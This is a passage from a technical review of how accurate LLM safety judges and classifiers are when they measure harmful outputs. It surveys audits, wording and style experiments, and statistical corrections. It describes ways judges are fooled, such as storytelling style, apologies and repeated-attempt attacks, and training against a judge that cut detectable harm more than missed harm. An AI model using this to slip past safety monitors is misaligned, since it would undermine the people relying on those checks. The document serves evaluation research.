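The choice of outputs probably made the judges look worse than they are. People labelled only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, so the harmless half of the test consists entirely of outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged wrongly. Accuracy on ordinary outputs may be much higher. The audit also cannot measure how much harm judges miss overall, because it excludes outputs that StrongREJECT did not flag. All four judges date from 2024.

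People rated 1,437 of the 6,642 labelled outputs (22%) as harmful and 5,205 (78%) as harmless. The paper swaps these two percentages, but it also notes that the counts fall as the human score rises from 1 to 5, which fits a mostly harmless sample. Nearly four in five of the labelled outputs were therefore false alarms by StrongREJECT. To check the labels, the researchers reviewed 90 of the labelling platform's assignments and agreed with 95% of them.

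Judges did much better in other audits. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), a Gemini judge agreed with one person on 95.4% of 1,050 prompt-response pairs and with another on 92.6%. The two people agreed with each other on 92.6%. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used Claude to judge responses in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. On 185 of these responses, Claude's verdicts on unsafe compliance had a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement) with the labels of one person who had not seen the verdicts. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), the majority vote of three open models matched human labels on about 94% of a sample of 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses per language.

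None of these three studies limited its sample to outputs another judge had flagged, which probably explains much of the gap. Their figures show that a judge can agree with a person about as well as a second person would. But a judge with 95% agreement can still make nearly all its errors in the same direction.

### Errors that run in one direction

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, trained models to refuse harmful requests and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the responses were safe. Two of the researchers labelled 200 responses as safe or unsafe without seeing the judge's verdicts or which model had written each response. The judge agreed with them on 93%, and 13 of its 14 errors were harmful responses it had labelled safe.

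The sample contained 100 responses with each verdict, so 13% of the "safe" verdicts and 1% of the "unsafe" verdicts were wrong. These figures do not give the judge's sensitivity in ordinary use. If a judge with the same error rates flagged 10% of a model's outputs, it would detect harm in 9.9% of outputs and miss it in another 11.7%, or more than half of the harmful outputs. The share missed could be lower in practice, because the sample included models without safety training, and "safe" verdicts on their outputs are more likely to be wrong.

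A newer judge also erred mostly by missing harm. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested how easily attackers can get help with weapons and cyberattacks from leading models. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each response on compliance, relevance and how many items it contained from a list of harmful details. An attack counted as successful only if all three scores passed a threshold, which makes misses more likely. Experienced testers labelled 600 attempts, counting an attack as successful only if the response gave specific, usable guidance toward the attacker's goal. The judge missed 23.6% of the attacks the testers labelled successful and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the rest.

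Even these figures may overstate the judge's accuracy, because reviewers relabelled only the 84 responses on which it had disagreed with a person. They reclassified 18 of these in the judge's favour, but could not have caught mistakes that the judge and the person had both made.

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, tested Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability of harm and no text. They used WildGuardTest, a public set of responses with human labels, and called a verdict confident if its probability was at least 93%. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses and never confidently flagged a harmless one. A later version of Jev confidently passed 29.

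WildGuard, an open classifier that labels both harm and refusals, shows the opposite tendency when researchers use its refusal label. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used that label on 150 small models. Two of the researchers labelled 400 responses to adversarial prompts without seeing WildGuard's labels. After they weighted the sample to represent all such responses, WildGuard's labels put non-refusals at 54.9% and the human labels at 29.7%. A non-refusal can be harmless, so this audit does not directly measure errors about harm. *PatchBench* (2026) compared WildGuard's refusal label with three people's labels on 202 items and found the same tendency but a much smaller gap.

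| Audit | Judge and label | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, harm | 0.5% | 6.5% |
| Timm and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini, successful attack | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| Lee, Moon and colleagues | Jev, harm (confident verdicts) | 0% | 1.9% |
| Chang and colleagues | WildGuard, non-refusal | 25.9% | 0.7% |
| *PatchBench* | WildGuard, non-refusal | 5.4% | 2.0% |

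The percentages are shares of all labelled responses, and they depend partly on how each team chose its sample.

The direction of the errors depends on the label as well as the judge. WildGuard's harm label errs mostly by missing harm. On the responses that Lee, Moon and colleagues used for Jev, it had 33 confident misses and one confident false alarm. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Fanar had 14 to 20 misses for every false alarm, though adding examples to its instructions cut the ratio to about five to one.

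A judge's average error can also depend on whose labels it is measured against. The Gemini judge in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* marked 163 pairs as harmful. One person marked 161 and the other 103, so the judge's average error was close to zero against the first person's labels and nearly 6 percentage points against the second's.

The assumption of zero mean error therefore fails for most of these judges. A constant offset would matter little, but WildGuard's overcount of non-refusals varied from 25 points in one audit to 3 in another.

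### Errors that depend on true harmfulness

The errors of a yes-or-no judge must depend on the true label, so an audit can only measure how strongly. In the 400-response audit by Chang and colleagues, WildGuard correctly classified 97.7% of the responses that people labelled non-refusals but only about 63% of those they labelled refusals. Its average error was therefore −0.02 for non-refusals and +0.37 for refusals.

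A numerical score could have classical error, in which case the average score would rise by one unit for every unit of true severity. *A Coin Flip for Safety* put the judges' scores and the human ratings on a common scale and found no consistent relation between them for outputs from Llama-3.1-8B. If the average score stays flat as severity rises, the error W − H falls by one unit for each unit of H, so it is far from independent of H. The result probably exaggerates the problem, because the sample included only outputs that scored above 0.5 with StrongREJECT, and restricting a sample in this way weakens the observed relation.

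Graded judges outside safety research also show a pattern inconsistent with classical error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that judges grading work against a written standard scored items lower than human raters did, and suggests that one possible reason is that the judges avoid top grades. A harm judge that avoided top scores would underrate the most severe outputs by the largest amount.

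Few audits of harm judges can test whether severity ratings are accurate. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model rated the severity of harm in counselling dialogues, and two experts checked 100 of them. The experts labelled each dialogue only as harmful or not, so their labels cannot show whether a dialogue rated 4 should have been rated 2. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or more as harmful when comparing them with the experts' labels. Agreement was between 77.9% and 86.8%, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

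The assumption that judge errors are independent of the truth is therefore false for verdicts and unsupported for scores. Testing it properly would require human severity ratings and a sample of outputs that no judge had selected, and none of these audits has both.

### Errors that depend on the prompt

The average accuracy of the four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* varied across HarmBench's harm categories, which include cybercrime, harassment and misinformation, and varied even more between individual requests. The judges averaged 70% on the 41 requests easiest to judge, compared with 57% on all 100 (one caption gives 53%). If the requests count equally, the judges averaged 48% at best on the other 59, slightly worse than guessing.

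Some of that spread is due to chance, because with about 27 outputs per request, a judge's measured accuracy on one request has a standard error of nearly 10 points. The researchers also used the same outputs to pick the easiest requests and to measure accuracy on them, so judges would probably score below 70% on new outputs for those requests.

Timm and colleagues give miss rates by type of harm:

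| Type of harm | Successful attacks | Missed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 44 | 11.4% |
| Chemical | 42 | 19.0% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 48 | 22.9% |
| Explosives | 52 | 26.9% |
| Biological | 60 | 33.3% |

The judge missed biological harm about three times as often as cyber harm. But the samples are small, and a chi-squared test on the five rates gives a p-value of about 0.11, so chance could explain the overall pattern.

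Larger differences appear between kinds of prompt. Chang and colleagues also audited 1,200 responses from 15 models on seven sets of prompts. WildGuard's accuracy was about 84% on the two sets of jailbreak prompts and between 90.5% and 93.6% on the other five. Overall accuracy was 88.0%, with a kappa of 0.52, below the 90% and 0.8 the researchers had predicted.

A judge's error can also change direction between types of prompt. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) compared Qwen3Guard, an open safety classifier, with human labels on 300 responses. On harmful prompts, the refusal rate was 82.0% by the classifier's labels and 76.7% by the human labels. On benign prompts, it was 16.7% and 23.3%, respectively. The classifier was 88.7% accurate overall, but it overcounted refusals on harmful prompts and undercounted them on benign ones, which made the models look better at telling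 the two apart.

The judge's errors also depend on the prompt. An analyst who knows which prompt features matter can estimate the errors separately for each feature, but the differences between individual requests suggest that broad harm categories will not capture all of the variation.

### Errors that depend on the model variant

Comparing two variants requires a judge that makes the same kinds of errors on both. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs and up to 58% of Gemma 27B's when the models received harmful requests directly. Averaged over the four judges, accuracy differed considerably between types of attack and was slightly lower on outputs from smaller models. The effect of an attack also depended on which model it targeted. These gaps are weak evidence of the direction of the errors, because accuracy combines misses and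 false alarms.

The audit also shows how an attack can exploit a judge's false alarms. One type of attack makes thousands of slightly different attempts and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged outputs that people considered harmful. Such an attack could also distort a comparison of variants, because it needs more attempts to succeed against a safer model, so the judge has more chances to raise a false alarm.

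Audits that compare unmodified models find smaller differences. The judge used by Timm and colleagues missed 24.7% of 85 successful attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% of 161 on Grok 4.3. They conclude that judge errors do not affect comparisons between models, but with samples this small, the true miss rates could easily differ by 10 points. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had no confirmed successful attacks in the sample, so the judge's miss rate on those models is unknown. An effective safety intervention creates the same problem, because it leaves few harmful outputs on which to test the judge.

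In the Arabic study, Qwen3Guard was 86.7% accurate on responses from Qwen models, its own family, and 90.0% accurate on responses from other models. The confidence interval for the gap runs from −3.3 to 10.3 points. WildGuard's accuracy across the 15 models that Chang and colleagues audited ranged from 78% to 95%, with overlapping intervals. They found no sign that its precision depended on a model's training data (p = 0.32), but they caution that this is not evidence of equal errors because they had only about 16 responses per dataset.

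*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of attacks that use images, is unusual in testing whether judge error changes with the experimental condition. One person labelled 250 responses from four conditions. Replacing the judge's verdicts with the human labels would raise the attack success rate by 7.2 points in the baseline condition and lower it by 3.4 points in another. The conditions would keep the same order, and the paper concludes that judge error does not alter its findings. But the difference between those two conditions would change by 10.6 points, more than twice the 4.86-point effect that Anthropic measured for its system prompt.

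A safety intervention can also change the style of outputs in ways that lead a judge to mislabel them. *AnchorRep* (2026) included 100 garbled outputs in a test of judges and counted them as safe, since they help nobody. WildGuard labelled 71% of them unsafe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* points out that at least one well-known defence trains models to respond to unsafe requests with meaningless text. With WildGuard as the judge, that defence could appear to fail when it was working.

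The problem is most serious when developers train a model against the same judge that later measures its harm. Lee, Moon and colleagues used Jev's probabilities as the reward for training Llama-3.1-8B. Training reduced harm, but the share of the remaining harm that Jev confidently passed rose from 14.3% early in training to 18.1% later in one run, and from 12.5% to 32.1% in another. With WildGuard as the reward, the share that WildGuard passed rose from 3.1% to 55.2% and from 1.5% to 33.0%. Training had reduced the harm that the judge could detect much more than the harm that it missed.

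The harm labels behind those figures came from another classifier, Qwen3Guard. People checked a sample from two other runs and found harm in only 13.3% of the responses that Jev passed and Qwen3Guard flagged. The exact shares are therefore unreliable, though a second reference model also showed increases in all four runs.

Kumar and colleagues used their judge to select the training data, though not as a reward. They argue that the judge's misses make them understate the improvement, because the standard method leaves more harm to be missed. That is true if the judge misses the same share of harm under each training method, but they do not break down their audit results by method.

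Judge errors may be similar across unmodified models, but the samples are too small to show this. When an intervention changes the style of outputs or uses the judge during training, it is a poor assumption that judge errors are independent of the model variant.

### Errors that judges share

If judges made errors independently, averaging enough of them would remove most of the noise. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found no clear relation between human ratings and scores averaged across several judges. It also measured each judge's accuracy on the outputs that the other three had all misjudged. Three of the four judges had overall accuracy of 51% to 59%, but on these outputs their accuracy fell to between 17% and 30%. With independent errors, it would have stayed about the same.

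The judges seem to err on the same outputs more often than they would by chance. Four independent judges with 55% accuracy would leave about 24% of outputs with at most one correct verdict, but the audit found 971 such outputs among 2,746, or 35%. Mistakes by the human labellers explain some of the excess, since a wrong label makes all four judges appear wrong together. If people mislabelled about 5% of outputs, as the researchers' review suggests, those mistakes would account for less than half of the excess.

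Judges from different developers miss many of the same responses. Of the 30 harmful responses that Jev confidently passed, Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. Lee, Moon and colleagues calculate that Llama Guard 3 would have missed about three of the 30 if its errors were independent of Jev's.

Chang and colleagues found that when WildGuard and Qwen3Guard agreed on whether a model had refused, they were right 91% to 95% of the time. When the two judges disagreed, WildGuard was right only about 40% of the time. A second judge can therefore help identify verdicts that need a human check, but it will miss errors that both judges make.

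Newer models are not clearly more accurate judges. Among four judges that Kumar and colleagues tested on their 200 responses, Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest agreement with people, at 82.0%, and the older GPT-4o-mini had the highest. In the human check by Lee, Moon and colleagues, 10 of the responses that Jev had confidently passed were harmful. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one, the same one. Among the responses about which Jev was unsure, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of the nine harmful ones and wrongly flagged 25.8% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4o-mini caught seven and wrongly flagged 58.1%.

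The human labels may account for those 10 misses as much as the judges do. The two people who labelled the responses had a kappa of only 0.21, and they never both labelled the same confident miss harmful.

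## Experiments that vary the judge's instructions or the text it reads

An audit against human labels can show that a judge makes more errors on one group of outputs than on another, but the groups usually differ in several ways, so it may not reveal the cause. An experiment can isolate a cause by changing one thing, such as the wording of the judge's instructions, while keeping the outputs the same. Because the outputs' true harmfulness doesn't change, any shift in the verdicts beyond ordinary variation between runs must come from a change in the judge's errors.

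### The wording of the instructions

Zhang wrote twelve versions of the instructions for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. All twelve defined harm as specific information that would help someone carry out the harmful request. In half of them, Zhang told the judge to assess each claim in a response separately, and in the other half to give a single overall assessment. Half of each group also included an expert persona for the judge. Each of the four combinations had three wordings. The judge applied every version to the same responses, which six models had given to 400 HarmBench requests.

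| Model | Lowest harm rate | Highest harm rate | Largest range from rewording alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 |

Rewording mattered more than the deliberate differences between versions. Switching from separate claims to an overall assessment raised the average harm rate from 10.7% to 13.6%, and dropping the persona raised it from 11.4% to 12.9%. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment cannot show which version is most accurate.

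The ranking of the models was fairly stable. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harm rate under all twelve versions, and the average rank correlation between versions (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings) was 0.89. But models with similar rates changed places. When Zhang repeatedly resampled the requests, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped order between versions in 83.6% of the resamples.

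The gap between models' harm rates was much less stable than their ranking. DeepSeek V3's harm rate exceeded GPT-4.1's by 10.1 points under one version of the judge's instructions and by 32.3 points under another. If these were two variants of the same model, with and without a safety intervention, the wording of the instructions could triple the estimated effect, even if the judge used the same instructions for both variants.

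A likely reason is that wording changes how strict the judge is. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) found that the tone of the instructions affected how generously judges scored search results far more than how they ranked them. For a harm judge, a change in strictness is like a change in the cut-off for harm. In the earlier example of normally distributed severity, a judge with no error and a cut-off of 1 would report harm rates of 15.9% and 6.7%, a reduction of 9.2 points. If a new wording lowers the cut-off to 0.5, the rates become 30.9% and 15.9%, and the reduction grows to 15.0 points. It grows because the rate rises more for the variant with more outputs near the cut-off.

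The variation in the harm rate between versions also depends on the topic of the request. Copyright requests made up a quarter of Zhang's set, and their harm rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with 5.4 points or less in every other category, so they account for most of the variation in the average rate. Zhang suggests that these responses are open to interpretation, for example when a model paraphrases a protected text. A developer could avoid much of this variation in the average by reporting copyright separately.

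Zhang relied on personal judgment that the wordings were equivalent. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had three annotators confirm that each rewritten safety policy kept its meaning. Their judges read records of AI agents' actions and labelled them safe or unsafe. Across four small judges, rewriting the policy changed between 1.1% and 7.6% of verdicts, after subtracting the share that changed when an identical prompt was rerun. The largest effect of a single kind of rewrite was 10.4%, for Gemini 3 Flash, when only the sentence structure changed. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front changed 9.1% of DeepSeek V3.2's verdicts.

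Controlling for noise made a large difference. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after a rewrite, but it also changed 6.8% when rerun on an unchanged prompt. A larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no sensitivity to rewrites beyond its rerun noise. One such judge is too few to show that stronger models solve the problem, and Zhang's judge was not a small model.

A judge's verdicts should change when its instructions change the definition of harm, but judges vary in how much theirs do. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* and found that under two altered definitions, only about 5% of verdicts changed when more than 15% should have. Under the standard definition, the judges were about as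 accurate whether or not the instructions included it.

The two studies changed different things, which may explain the gap. Weng and colleagues changed how serious a violation had to be, while one of the definitions Alloula and colleagues tested changed which topics counted, making any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. When Alloula and colleagues gave judges the same rules but asked them to sort prompts into "1" and "2" without mentioning safety, the judges followed the altered rules more than twice as well. The judges could apparently apply the rules, but when asked about safety they used a view of it learned in training. If a developer has an unusual policy on one topic, the judge's errors are therefore likely to concentrate in that topic.

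### What the judge is told about the case

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, kept the responses and grading instructions fixed and added a short note about how the verdicts would be used. Depending on the note, low scores would lead to the model's retraining or permanent removal, or high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. For responses to HarmBench requests, the table gives the share that each judge called unsafe without a note and the range of shifts in that share, in percentage points, across the three notes.

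| Type of response | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer | 10.0% (−2.7) | 9.4% (−3.9 to −1.3) | 14.0% (−2.0 to +1.4) |
| Borderline answer | 38.7% (−6.0 to −4.0) | 33.1% (−9.8 to −2.3) | 38.7% (−7.3 to −5.3) |
| Overtly harmful answer | 96.0% (−4.0 to −1.3) | 73.5% (−3.7 to +0.5) | 86.7% (−5.3 to +2.7) |
| Refusal | 0.0% (0.0) | 1.3% (−1.3 to −0.7) | 0.7% (−0.7) |

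The notes made all three judges more lenient on borderline answers and had almost no effect on refusals. The largest shift, from 33.1% to 23.3%, came from the note about releasing the model, which the researchers had expected to make judges stricter. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences.

These results are less uniform than the paper's conclusion of "consistent leniency bias" suggests. On a second set of prompts, from WildGuard, the shifts for borderline answers ranged from −6.5 to +2.4 points, and Qwen2.5-72B became slightly stricter or did not change. Each cell contains about 150 responses, so a 2-point shift is about three verdicts. The researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 with random sampling but did not measure how much its verdicts vary between identical runs.

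*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that could run code and query databases to check whether an AI agent had completed its task. A false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts. A note that named a reviewer but made no claim had about the same effect as neutral text of equal length. These judges assessed task success, but harm comparisons could have a similar problem. If the judge can tell which variant has extra safety training, it could treat that as a hint about the verdict for that variant only. Developers should remove variant names and earlier verdicts from what the judge reads.

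### Surface style

Removing labels does not help if the intervention changes the style of the outputs. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 judges which of two models' answers was safer, then changed a surface feature in only one model's answers. Adding an apology without removing the harmful content raised that model's win rate by up to 15 points, although with one judge it lowered the rate by 8. Adding a reference to a source lowered the win rate by up to 8 points, while longer phrasing changed it by less than 2.5. The judges that agreed most with people were not reliably the least sensitive to style.

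All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier, and choosing the safer of two answers is a different task from labelling one answer harmful. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open safety classifiers on the second task. They had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses in other styles. Human labels of the rewrites matched the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the harmfulness had hardly changed. In a storytelling style, the share of harmful responses that the HarmBench classifier missed rose from 12% to 36%. ShieldGemma's rose from 50% to 70% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer, but its false alarms rose from 12% to 18%. A bullet-point style had little effect on any of the classifiers. A single response changes these rates by 2 percentage points, so the smaller changes could be chance.

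Numerical scores are also sensitive to style. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), three judges rated the quality of answers from 1 to 10. Rewriting the answers in a fearful tone lowered the average rating by 0.44, 0.86 or 1.95 points, depending on the judge.

### Which shifts cancel in a comparison

Suppose a developer sorts outputs into kinds, such as refusals and borderline answers. Let s₀(k) and s₁(k) be the shares of kind k among outputs without and with the intervention, and r(k) the share of that kind that the judge flags. The measured reduction in harm is

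Σₖ [s₀(k) − s₁(k)] r(k).

If a new wording adds the same amount to every r(k), the reduction does not change, because each variant's shares add up to 1. But in the experiments on wording and context, r(k) shifted more for some kinds of output than for others. Those shifts cancel only if both variants produce the same mix of outputs, and an effective intervention changes the mix.

For example, suppose borderline answers make up 50% of outputs without the intervention and 10% with it, and the rest are refusals. At DeepSeek-V3's rates without a note, the measured harm rates are 19.7% and 4.5%, a reduction of 15.2 points. With the note about releasing the model, the judge's rates fall to 31.3% for borderline answers and zero for refusals. This makes the measured reduction 12.5 points, even though the judge read the same note for both variants.

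A change in style is worse because r(k) then differs between the variants. Suppose 20% of outputs are harmful under both variants, and the intervention's only effect is to turn plain answers into stories. At the error rates that Eiras and colleagues measured, the harm rate measured by the HarmBench classifier would fall from 35.2% to 24.0%, while the rate measured by Llama Guard 3 would rise from 28.8% to 34.0%. Few interventions would change style so drastically, but models often apologise when they refuse, so safety training can easily change the tone of a model's answers.

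This is differential error. Corrected score estimation cannot remove it because the method assumes that errors average zero for both variants. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's tests, a panel of judges with opposing biases reduced the effects of style but did not eliminate them. To measure the remaining effects, a developer needs human labels on outputs from both variants.

### Constructed answers and reliability coefficients

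Researchers can also avoid human labels by constructing answers for which they already know the correct verdict. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, gave two judges 102 pairs of identical answers, for which the correct verdict is a tie. Neither judge ever preferred one copy, under neutral or strict instructions. But when one answer was better, the strict instructions lowered the share of correct choices from 82.4% to 58.8% for one judge and from 87.3% to 79.4% for the other. A developer who tests a judge only on identical answers would not notice that it misses real differences.

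*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* describes a test with more detailed answers. Each response answered a science question and contained a random subset of the facts on a ten-item checklist. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which facts were present. On the 180 responses with usable verdicts, it accepted 10.4% of the absent facts and rejected only 0.1% of the present ones, so it overstated the number of facts in a response by 0.46 on average. Three of the 13 questions accounted for 46 of the 85 errors.

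The total score looks like a numerical measurement, but its error is not classical. If H of the ten facts are present, the average error at these rates is

0.104(10 − H) − 0.001H.

That is +0.83 for a response with two facts and about +0.10 for one with nine. The judge would therefore shrink a difference between two variants' average totals by about 10%. A harm score that counts items on a checklist could have the same problem.

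An analyst who wants to apply a corrected score to such totals needs the error variance, and may be tempted to get it from a standard reliability coefficient. A common choice for yes-or-no items is KR-20:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × [1 − Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/s²],

where K is the number of items, pⱼ is the share of responses marked as containing item j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The coefficient is easy to compute because it needs only one run of the judge and no human labels. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a perfect scorer would have looked no more reliable than this judge.

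KR-20 measures whether the items rank responses consistently, not whether the verdicts are correct. A response that contains the first fact but lacks the second lowers the coefficient even when both verdicts are right.

Treating KR-20 as reliability gives an error variance of (1 − KR-20)s², where s is the standard deviation of the totals. The correct totals had a standard deviation of 2.16 and a KR-20 of 0.523, so the formula gives a perfect scorer an error variance of about 2.2 instead of zero. The judge's actual error variance was about 0.7. If the correct totals were the exposure in a regression, the analyst would divide the slope by 0.523 and nearly double an estimate that was already right.

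The coefficient also depends on which responses the judge scores. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when the responses were similar in quality to 0.68 when they varied widely. A safety intervention that turns most answers into refusals would make the responses more alike and could lower the coefficient even if the judge's accuracy stayed the same.

The paper suggests scoring the same responses under several wordings of the instructions to capture some of the variation that repeated calls with one prompt miss. Three wordings are too few, because in simulations with three, the estimated variance due to wording was typically off by about as much as the variance itself. More wordings would make the estimate more precise but would not reveal an error that the judge makes under all of them, such as accepting absent facts. Measuring that error requires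 human labels or answers whose truth is known.

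## Comparing harm rates from yes-or-no verdicts

A developer can use a calibration set to correct the harm rates of two variants for the judge's errors. The correction can remove the bias or make it worse, depending mainly on whether the human labels come from one variant or from both.

### How judge error changes a harm rate

Let p be a variant's true harm rate and q the share of its outputs that the judge flags. The flagged outputs are the harmful ones that the judge catches plus the harmless ones that it flags wrongly, so

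q = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p) = Jp + (1 − Sp),

where Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity and J = Se + Sp − 1. The judge flags a share 1 − Sp even when nothing is harmful, and each extra point of true harm adds only J points to the measured rate. If the judge has the same error rates on both variants, the false alarms cancel in the difference:

q₀ − q₁ = J(p₀ − p₁),

where 0 marks the variant without the intervention and 1 the variant with it. A judge with a J of 0.75 reports three quarters of the true reduction. The sign is right as long as J is positive.

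Lee and colleagues show that a single measured rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp) and too low when the true rate is above it.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for p gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978):

p̂ = (q + Sp − 1)/J.

As an example, take the error rates of GPT-4o-mini in the audit by Kumar and colleagues. It flagged 99 of 112 harmful responses and passed 87 of 88 harmless ones, so sensitivity is 0.884, specificity is 0.989 and J is 0.873. Suppose it flags 20% of outputs without the intervention and 10% with it. The corrected rates are

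(0.20 − 0.011)/0.873 = 21.6% and (0.10 − 0.011)/0.873 = 10.2%,

and the estimated reduction grows from 10 points to 11.5.

The error rates are estimates too, so the confidence interval has to be wider than the usual one for a percentage. Lee and colleagues give a 95% interval for n judged outputs and a calibration set with m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless outputs:

p̂ + d ± (1.96/J) √[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p̂)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p̂² Se(1 − Se)/m₁].

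The three terms under the root are the uncertainty in the measured rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. Before using the formula, the developer adds one success and one failure to the counts behind Se and Sp, so 99/112 becomes 100/114 and 87/88 becomes 88/90, and adds about two of each to the count of flagged outputs. The small shift d is

d = 2 × 1.96² × [p̂ Se(1 − Se)/m₁ − (1 − p̂) Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀].

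With 1,000 outputs per variant, the intervals run from 16.6% to 25.2% without the intervention and from 5.2% to 13.1% with it. A company that required a harm rate below 12% could not be confident that the variant with the intervention met the limit, even though its estimate is 10.2%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem of certifying that a failure rate is below a safety threshold when the judge is imperfect.

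The two intervals overlap, but they share the same calibration errors, so little can be inferred about the difference from the overlap. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the specificity term cancels when both variants use one calibration set, so the estimated difference is (q₀ − q₁)/J. For two independent sets of 1,000 outputs, the 11.5-point reduction has an interval from about 7.8 to 15.1 points. If both variants answered the same prompts, the developer should calculate the variance from the difference in verdicts on each prompt, which usually gives a narrower interval.

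For the variant with the intervention, two thirds of the variance comes from the specificity, because most of its outputs are harmless and a small error in the false alarm rate affects all of them. Lee and colleagues work out how to divide a fixed number of labels. When the judge is accurate, the best ratio of harmless to harmful outputs in the calibration set is about

(1/q − 1) √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)],

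which is 3.8 to 1 for this variant.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues show in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that a poorly measured specificity can make a corrected estimate imprecise. In a survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the specificity estimate came from only 32 uninfected people.

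The formula can also return impossible values. If GPT-4o-mini flagged 0.5% of a very safe variant's outputs, the corrected harm rate would be −0.7%, because 0.5% is less than the 1.1% of harmless outputs that the judge is assumed to flag by mistake. Edwards and colleagues explain that, unless such a result is due to chance, the assumed error rates must be wrong for the data.

A developer with human labels could also ignore the judge and report the share that people labelled harmful. Lee and colleagues compare the two options, assuming an unlimited supply of judge verdicts. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the true harm rate is 10%, both must exceed about 93% before the judge improves on the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough at any true rate. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate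 enough on AlpacaEval, which they consider an easier task.

The way the developer picks outputs for labelling matters as well. Because the sample of Kumar and colleagues had equal numbers of each verdict, its sensitivity of 0.884 is too high for a variant with a measured rate of 10%. Picking by verdict does preserve the share of harmful outputs within each verdict (99% of flagged responses and 13% of the rest). If those shares held for both variants, their true harm rates would be

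0.99 × 20% + 0.13 × 80% = 30.2% and 0.99 × 10% + 0.13 × 90% = 21.6%.

The same 200 labels give a reduction of 11.5 or 8.6 points, depending on what the developer assumes is constant. Rogan–Gladen assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both variants. The other calculation assumes that a given verdict implies the same chance of harm in both. This second assumption usually fails when the true harm rate changes, which is what an intervention is meant to achieve. Labeling a random sample of each variant's outputs avoids the need for either assumption.

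### When the judge treats the variants differently

Suppose two variants are both truly harmful 10% of the time and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both. Its specificity is 0.95 for the variant without the intervention and 0.99 for the variant with it, perhaps because the intervention removed a style that triggers false alarms. The measured rates are

0.90 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5% and 0.90 × 10% + 0.01 × 90% = 9.9%.

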